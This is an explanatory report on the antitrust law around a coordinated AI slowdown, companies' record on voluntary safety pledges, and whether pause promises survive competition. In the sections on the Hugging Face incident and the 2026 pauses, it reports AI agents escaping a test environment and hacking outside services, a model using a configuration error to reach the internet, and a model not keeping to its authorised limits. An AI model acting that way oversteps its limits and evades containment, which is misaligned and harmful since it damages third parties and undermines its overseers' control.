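The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct covered by the notice can recover only its actual losses, rather than three times as much. A court can still find the venture illegal.

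A joint laboratory that tested models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify as a joint venture under the Act. An agreement to pause could not easily qualify, because the Act's definition excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. OpenAI and Google could share the cost of developing a safety test under the Act, but it would not protect a promise to halt their separate training runs. The Act also does not cover a boycott of a third developer.

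### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers are asking a court to treat the companies' talk of slowing down as an illegal agreement. On 18 September 2026, they filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the four companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

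The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes, and rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* traces the alleged coordination to July 2026, when leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) recounts that Musk shared the essay about an hour after publication with the comment "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis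 Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs treat those messages as acceptance.

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating.

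A public agreement can be as illegal as a secret one, but these statements leave doubt about whether there was an agreement. They set no cap, date or length for a pause. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior alone is not enough. OpenAI did pause some training in the summer, but after its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which would explain the pause without an agreement. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact between the companies, though he was talking about work on safety.

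The court does not seem to have reached these questions yet. SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That decision does not settle whether the four companies broke the law.

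The plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would be hard to sustain, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law does not forbid rivals from lobbying together for a law, even one that would hurt a competitor. The Accord companies can therefore campaign jointly for a statute that would stop Microsoft from training, though they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to cut off its supply of chips.

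On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If they won, the court's order would bind those companies whether or not they had signed a pledge, but it would not ordinarily bind Microsoft, which is not a defendant.

### The dispute over a waiver

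Amodei's essay asked the US government to mediate between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver would not allow one, because it would cover only conversations.

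The phrase "moat-digging" came from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair. He told an audience in Washington that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was more open to discussion, with its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, saying that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

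Supporters of antitrust protection for developers that agree to slow down argue that only an agreement can stop the race, and that antitrust law makes such an agreement legally risky to sign. An article in Lawfare explains that each developer may keep going because it believes it is more careful than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

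OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may already be holding back joint work on unreleased models. But developers also have commercial reasons to keep those models from competitors, so an antitrust waiver might change less than its supporters hope.

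The lack of official guidance adds to the uncertainty. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ITIF complains in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that this removed "safety zones", including one for joint research. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for AI safety and security, while the American Antitrust Institute urged them to have no safe harbours at all.

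Critics of an exemption worry about who would write the rules. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can pass it. Large developers could delay a smaller rival by choosing expensive tests or thresholds that their own models have already met. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but Cohere signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul text, so he is hardly an opponent of safety pledges in general.

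Many antitrust lawyers think developers can do much of the safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more coordination than the debate suggests. His firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers joint safety testing and sharing threat information lawful, according to Legal 500, but thinks the rule of reason is a weak basis for a pact to slow innovation.

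In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Developers could share warnings about AI models in a similar way. They can also describe a planned project to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and according to Mondaq, the 2014 approach probably would not resolve questions about the pace of development.

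Even if Congress granted the narrow waiver, members would probably gain no power over a developer that refused to join. When Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law in 2015, it stated that the exemption did not cover boycotts or exchanges about future competitive planning. An AI waiver on that model would let Anthropic tell Google about a dangerous capability, but cutting off Safe Superintelligence's chips would require a much broader exemption, which Ferguson and Gomez would have more reason to oppose.

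The Accord promises regular meetings to set standards, but Legal 500 stresses that the government gave the companies no immunity. A federal prosecution over the meetings would be awkward, since the president himself brought the companies together. In a similar case, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity.

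Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide firmer legal protection. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to meet a threat to national defence. The Trump administration used it in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies. An AI pause might also qualify, but companies would join by choice, so Microsoft could still decline.

### Coordinated pausing

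*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes tying pauses to test results. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops certain work. The other developers are told and stop related work too. They all resume only after they have studied the capability and met agreed safety conditions. An article in Lawfare calls such a scheme a hard case for antitrust law.

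Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the first, pausing is entirely voluntary, and public pressure is the only means of persuasion. A developer that ignores the scheme risks bad publicity but can keep training. This version carries the least antitrust risk as long as each company decides independently, though the *Buist* plaintiffs are trying to use public statements of support as evidence of an agreement.

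In the second version, developers agree in advance to pause together under set conditions. A company outside the agreement has no duty to stop when someone else's model fails. It could use the pause to catch up, and might even learn from news of the failure that a valuable capability is within reach. The participants would also have made a mutual promise that a court could treat as a restriction on output.

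In the third version, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. An auditor could make the tests more consistent and keep trade secrets away from competitors. But the auditor has no right to examine the models of a developer that has not hired it, so a dangerous model there might never trigger a pause. An auditor would not remove the antitrust problem either, because the developers would still have agreed with each other to stop.

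In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Such a US law would cover Microsoft but not Moonshot's work in China. Companies obeying the law would not need a pact with their competitors, so section 1 would no longer be an obstacle.

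## Have AI companies kept the safety pledges they signed?

AI companies have only partly kept their safety pledges. Most Seoul signatories have published the safety frameworks they promised, but far fewer companies have shown that they secure and test their models as they said they would. There is little evidence that signing a pledge changed any company's behavior.

### The White House commitments

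The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen companies that signed the eight commitments to the Biden White House, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's wording. For example, it split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

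A company earned a point only if its own public documents from up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

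Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because a company that makes no audio or image models could get a full score without doing anything. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights by either of the paper's two averages, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but is given full marks in the table of scores. Scores were also low for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and for red-teaming (35%), which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming.

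A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires companies to disclose anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the eleven companies with no points may have had decent security that they did not describe publicly. Others had little to protect, because they mostly do not develop models.

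The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the researchers rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

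Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review that had broadly similar results. A year after the first signing, the magazine asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

### The Seoul deadline

Signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and outsiders can easily check whether they did. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

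*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four published frameworks in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. By March 2025, METR counted twelve. The new ones came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, and several of these companies published theirs in the last days before the summit. Ten of the original sixteen signatories then had a framework, if xAI's draft counts, as did two of the four companies that signed later.

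Progress then stopped, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve companies with published policies. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, as failing to honour the commitment.

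Mistral and Zhipu still had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by checking each part of the Seoul promise. It concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part. Meta and xAI fell short even though Meta had published a framework by then and xAI had published a draft.

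It is harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by vague wording, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

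One remedy would be for outside reviewers to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them. Without them, the public must rely mostly on the companies' own accounts. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence, Anthropic and Meta describe their frameworks as substantially implemented, while the entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI describe implementation as still in progress.

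### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, and anyone could use it for free. Google published no model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, so it is not a neutral source, but most of its case relies on publicly available dates.

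On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a card a week later, together with a "preview" version of the model, but the card did not mention outside testing. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google added a reference to external testers on 28 April but did not name them then or in the reports it published up to June.

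That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Fortune, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google also said it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

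The case against Google is stronger under the White House pledge, which calls for a report on every significant new public release of a model more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that the model fell outside the pledge. The label "experimental" is a weak defense when the whole public can use the product. But the pledge sets no deadline for the report, so Google could argue that a model card published 22 days after release still met it.

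The Seoul text leaves companies more discretion. Signatories must assess risks before deployment, and Google maintained that it had tested the model. They need to use outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the British institute the model late was not a clear breach. Google's compliance is more doubtful on the commitment to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, because its documents did not name any government tester for months. Even PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the commitment on risk assessment.

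### xAI's draft and final frameworks

xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft, and an early version of METR's list labelled it as one. The draft applied to unspecified future models that were not yet in development, so it put no limits on the models xAI was then selling. xAI promised a revised version within three months, but that date passed in May without one. The final framework came out in August 2025, a month after xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

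Whether xAI kept its promise depends on whether a draft counts as a safety framework. The Seoul text does not forbid drafts, and a new company might reasonably publish one for comment. But signatories were supposed to explain how they would keep their models' risks below set thresholds, and xAI's draft could not do that because it covered none of the company's existing models. xAI also missed the later deadline it had set itself.

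Outside reviewers for the 2026 Future of Life Institute index found no procedure in the final version of xAI's framework linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". If they are right, xAI has a framework but has left out a central part of what it promised at Seoul. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for this edition, so the reviewers relied on what it had made public.

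### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

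Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding.

The grades are expert opinions about evidence that the companies largely control. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that poor transparency can look the same as poor safety. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

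One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. But the reviewers come from outside the institute, and Zhipu got a D- even though its chief executive signed the call.

A good grade can also depend on how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it had an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. These findings are compatible because a company can give a government access to its models without promising to report such incidents.

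### Signatories and non-signatories

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed the White House pledge, so their study cannot show whether signatories behave better than other companies. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison, because only seven of its nine companies signed at Seoul. Its scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
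|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. But Zhipu and Mistral, the signatories that never published the safety framework they promised, average 0.61, slightly less than the non-signatories. Each pair received one D- and one F for safety frameworks.

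Both non-signatories are Chinese, so the comparison can't separate the effect of signing from that of nationality. Of the three Chinese companies, only Zhipu signed, and its overall score differs from Alibaba's by 0.01. The Future of Life Institute attributes all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership, which would explain why signing made so little difference.

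DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed the Chinese commitments, and the index does not grade Moonshot or Safe Superintelligence. It therefore has no grade for a developer that has made no commitments.

Part of the signatories' lead comes from how the institute built the index. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in something voluntary, including the Seoul pledge itself and the institute's survey. The five companies that answered the survey rank above the four that did not. Those five may be more careful, but they also gave the reviewers more evidence to credit.

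Even if signatories clearly behaved better than non-signatories, that would not prove that signing improved anyone's conduct, because companies that already took safety seriously had less to lose by signing. Four of the twelve frameworks were public before the companies behind them signed. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, months before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the summit and may have timed the release with the summit in mind. Magic published its framework in July 2024 and signed the following February.

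In the White House scores, the companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and these six had the highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, never joined and scored 37%. But Inflection is only one case, and it is unusual because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

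Neither study compares a company's private practice before and after it signed, or compares similar companies of which only one signed, so neither can isolate the effect of signing.

### Which promises companies keep

The evidence is strongest for the effect of a deadline on whether companies publish frameworks. The number of frameworks tripled in the six months around the Paris summit, and no new company joined METR's list in the nine months after March 2025. Publicity around the summit may have mattered as much as the date. A deadline can also lead a company to publish a document with little in it, as xAI did with its draft.

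Companies also seem to keep easy promises more often than demanding ones. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models can do, which helps to sell the models. All sixteen also got credit for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. At most three could show that they had a programme to detect insider threats, or that they had tested for every type of risk the pledge names.

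Nobody has measured how demanding each promise was, and difficulty does not fully explain which ones companies kept. None of the sixteen companies got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which is not the most demanding promise on the list. Still, the pattern is discouraging for a moratorium, because companies would give up far more by halting training than by doing anything these studies credited them with.

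Specific wording makes failure easier to see, but there is little sign that it makes companies comply. The promise on model weights was among the more specific in the White House text, and companies scored worst on it. They averaged 55% on a much vaguer commitment to research on social risks, which includes "protecting children", partly because so many activities could count. Wang and colleagues still recommend precise wording, because without it nobody can agree on what a company is required to do.

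The evidence that outside checks improve compliance is the weakest, because the pledges used hardly any. Google published its Gemini card a week after Fortune's report and mentioned external testers twelve days after that. Press attention may have led Google to publish sooner, but Google may also have already planned to publish a card with the preview.

The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which members share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so. It did not disclose which companies had shared what, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much was shared.

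### The 2026 Accord

The White House Accord came too late for any of these studies to cover it. Researchers will have trouble scoring it because its signatories give an opinion about what companies ought to do. They state that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls and audits.

A former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticises this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, an agreement that CFIUS negotiates with a company to reduce such risks must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official argues that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The text uses a firm "will" only for the companies' regular meetings.

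Outsiders could at least check whether each signatory has hired an external auditor and set up a board committee. The audits would be hard to compare because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, there is no single testing method.

It will also be hard to tell what the Accord has changed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had all documented some outside testing of their models by the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. An audit of a company's internal controls would go further. But if these five companies only report more outside tests in 2027, they will be continuing something they did before they signed.

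## Do promises to pause hold when competitors keep going?

Promises to pause have held up poorly under competition. Anthropic made the strongest one in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, before any rival had forced a decision. OpenAI's promise lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Yet both companies stopped some of their work in 2026 while competitors kept training, though usually no promise required them to stop.

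### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The commitment covered training as well as release and did not depend on what anyone else did, so it was about as close to a moratorium as a single company can promise.

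But Anthropic could still rewrite the policy, and in May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The company made it shortly before first applying the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

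Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own promises when a model could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal and misuse it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, close logging of its internal work and regular public reports. The recommended level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, while developers inside one would not have to treat each other as threats. An outsider would therefore make everyone else spend more on security, even if it never built a dangerous model itself.

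Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### What Anthropic promises with and without a lead

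An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay. It covers "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, the policy commits it to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The policy does not say how many months make a lead significant.

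Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If it learns only that a rival has a better safeguard that would be cheap to copy, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

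Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and cannot show that the model is safe, whether or not that competitor has signed a pledge. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' private work, so Anthropic is not bound to wait when it is in doubt. According to the appendix, Anthropic will in many cases not have enough information to tell which scenario it is in.

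In those cases, Anthropic mostly has a duty to explain its decision. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a report comparing its safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These steps would not prevent Anthropic from continuing to train, but they would make that decision more visible and perhaps more embarrassing.

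In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even where its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not require it. The July edition, version 3.4 (2026), still included the appendix on competitors.

### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's defenders say it gave up less than it seemed to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The author accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

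Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how to read the older promises. One quoted an essay on commitments by developers to delay development "if needed" so that safeguards can be ready in time. The commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when other groups do not delay. But the same essay warned that voluntary commitments could be too hard to enforce universally, so the doubt about rivals predated 2026.

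The timing gives critics a better argument, because Anthropic loosened the policy as it was becoming harder to satisfy. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company reported that it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it concluded that the model had not. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have led to a pause, since the policy required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models.

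Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would leave the frontier to its competitors. But that is a weaker reason for withdrawing the promise when Anthropic did, because according to the policy itself, the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen", and the old text already allowed for revision if it did.

Amodei has since made a much more general promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that Amodei does not explain why he would notice this in time, or why he would then stop. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If Amodei would oppose even that, competition is not his only reason for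 rejecting a pause.

### Similar clauses at other companies

The "Marginal risk" clause of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases or develops a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

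Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause when it appeared. The last condition is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety", but it is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself assesses that risk.

The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The clause on competitors covers this level too, so OpenAI could in principle respond to a reckless rival by lowering the standard for ending the halt.

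Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework went further than OpenAI's in one respect. It recommended its protections to the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception did not require a specific triggering event.

Meta's framework of the same month depended on competitors less directly. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic outcomes if it could not reduce the risk. Under that wording, Meta might not have to stop if its model gave attackers no more help than a rival's existing model, so a rival's careless release could raise the level of danger at which Meta would have to stop.

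### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, which it investigated with METR, Redwood Research (a safety group) and CrowdStrike (a security company). Altman called it the first such incident he had felt "very viscerally", as quoted in ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

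### What developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a longer, two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour) for the company's latest models intended for release.

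By then OpenAI had another reason for caution, having announced on 7 August that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed work on the model and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

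The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt a Critical model. OpenAI continued some Astra training after 7 August, provided it met new security rules. OpenAI can argue that it only suspected the model was Critical at that point, and that it had written the required standards by the time it was sure. But OpenAI decided both when Astra crossed the threshold and when the standards were adequate, so the framework never clearly obliged it to stop. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on competitors in either announcement.

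The next pause covered more of OpenAI's work and was shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. For 11 days, until 1 October, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its research environment. They found unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which the company then closed.

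At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model it had already scheduled for release.

Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

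Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was different because Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. The company moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it is using the time to protect its model weights against theft and make its models behave more reliably. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

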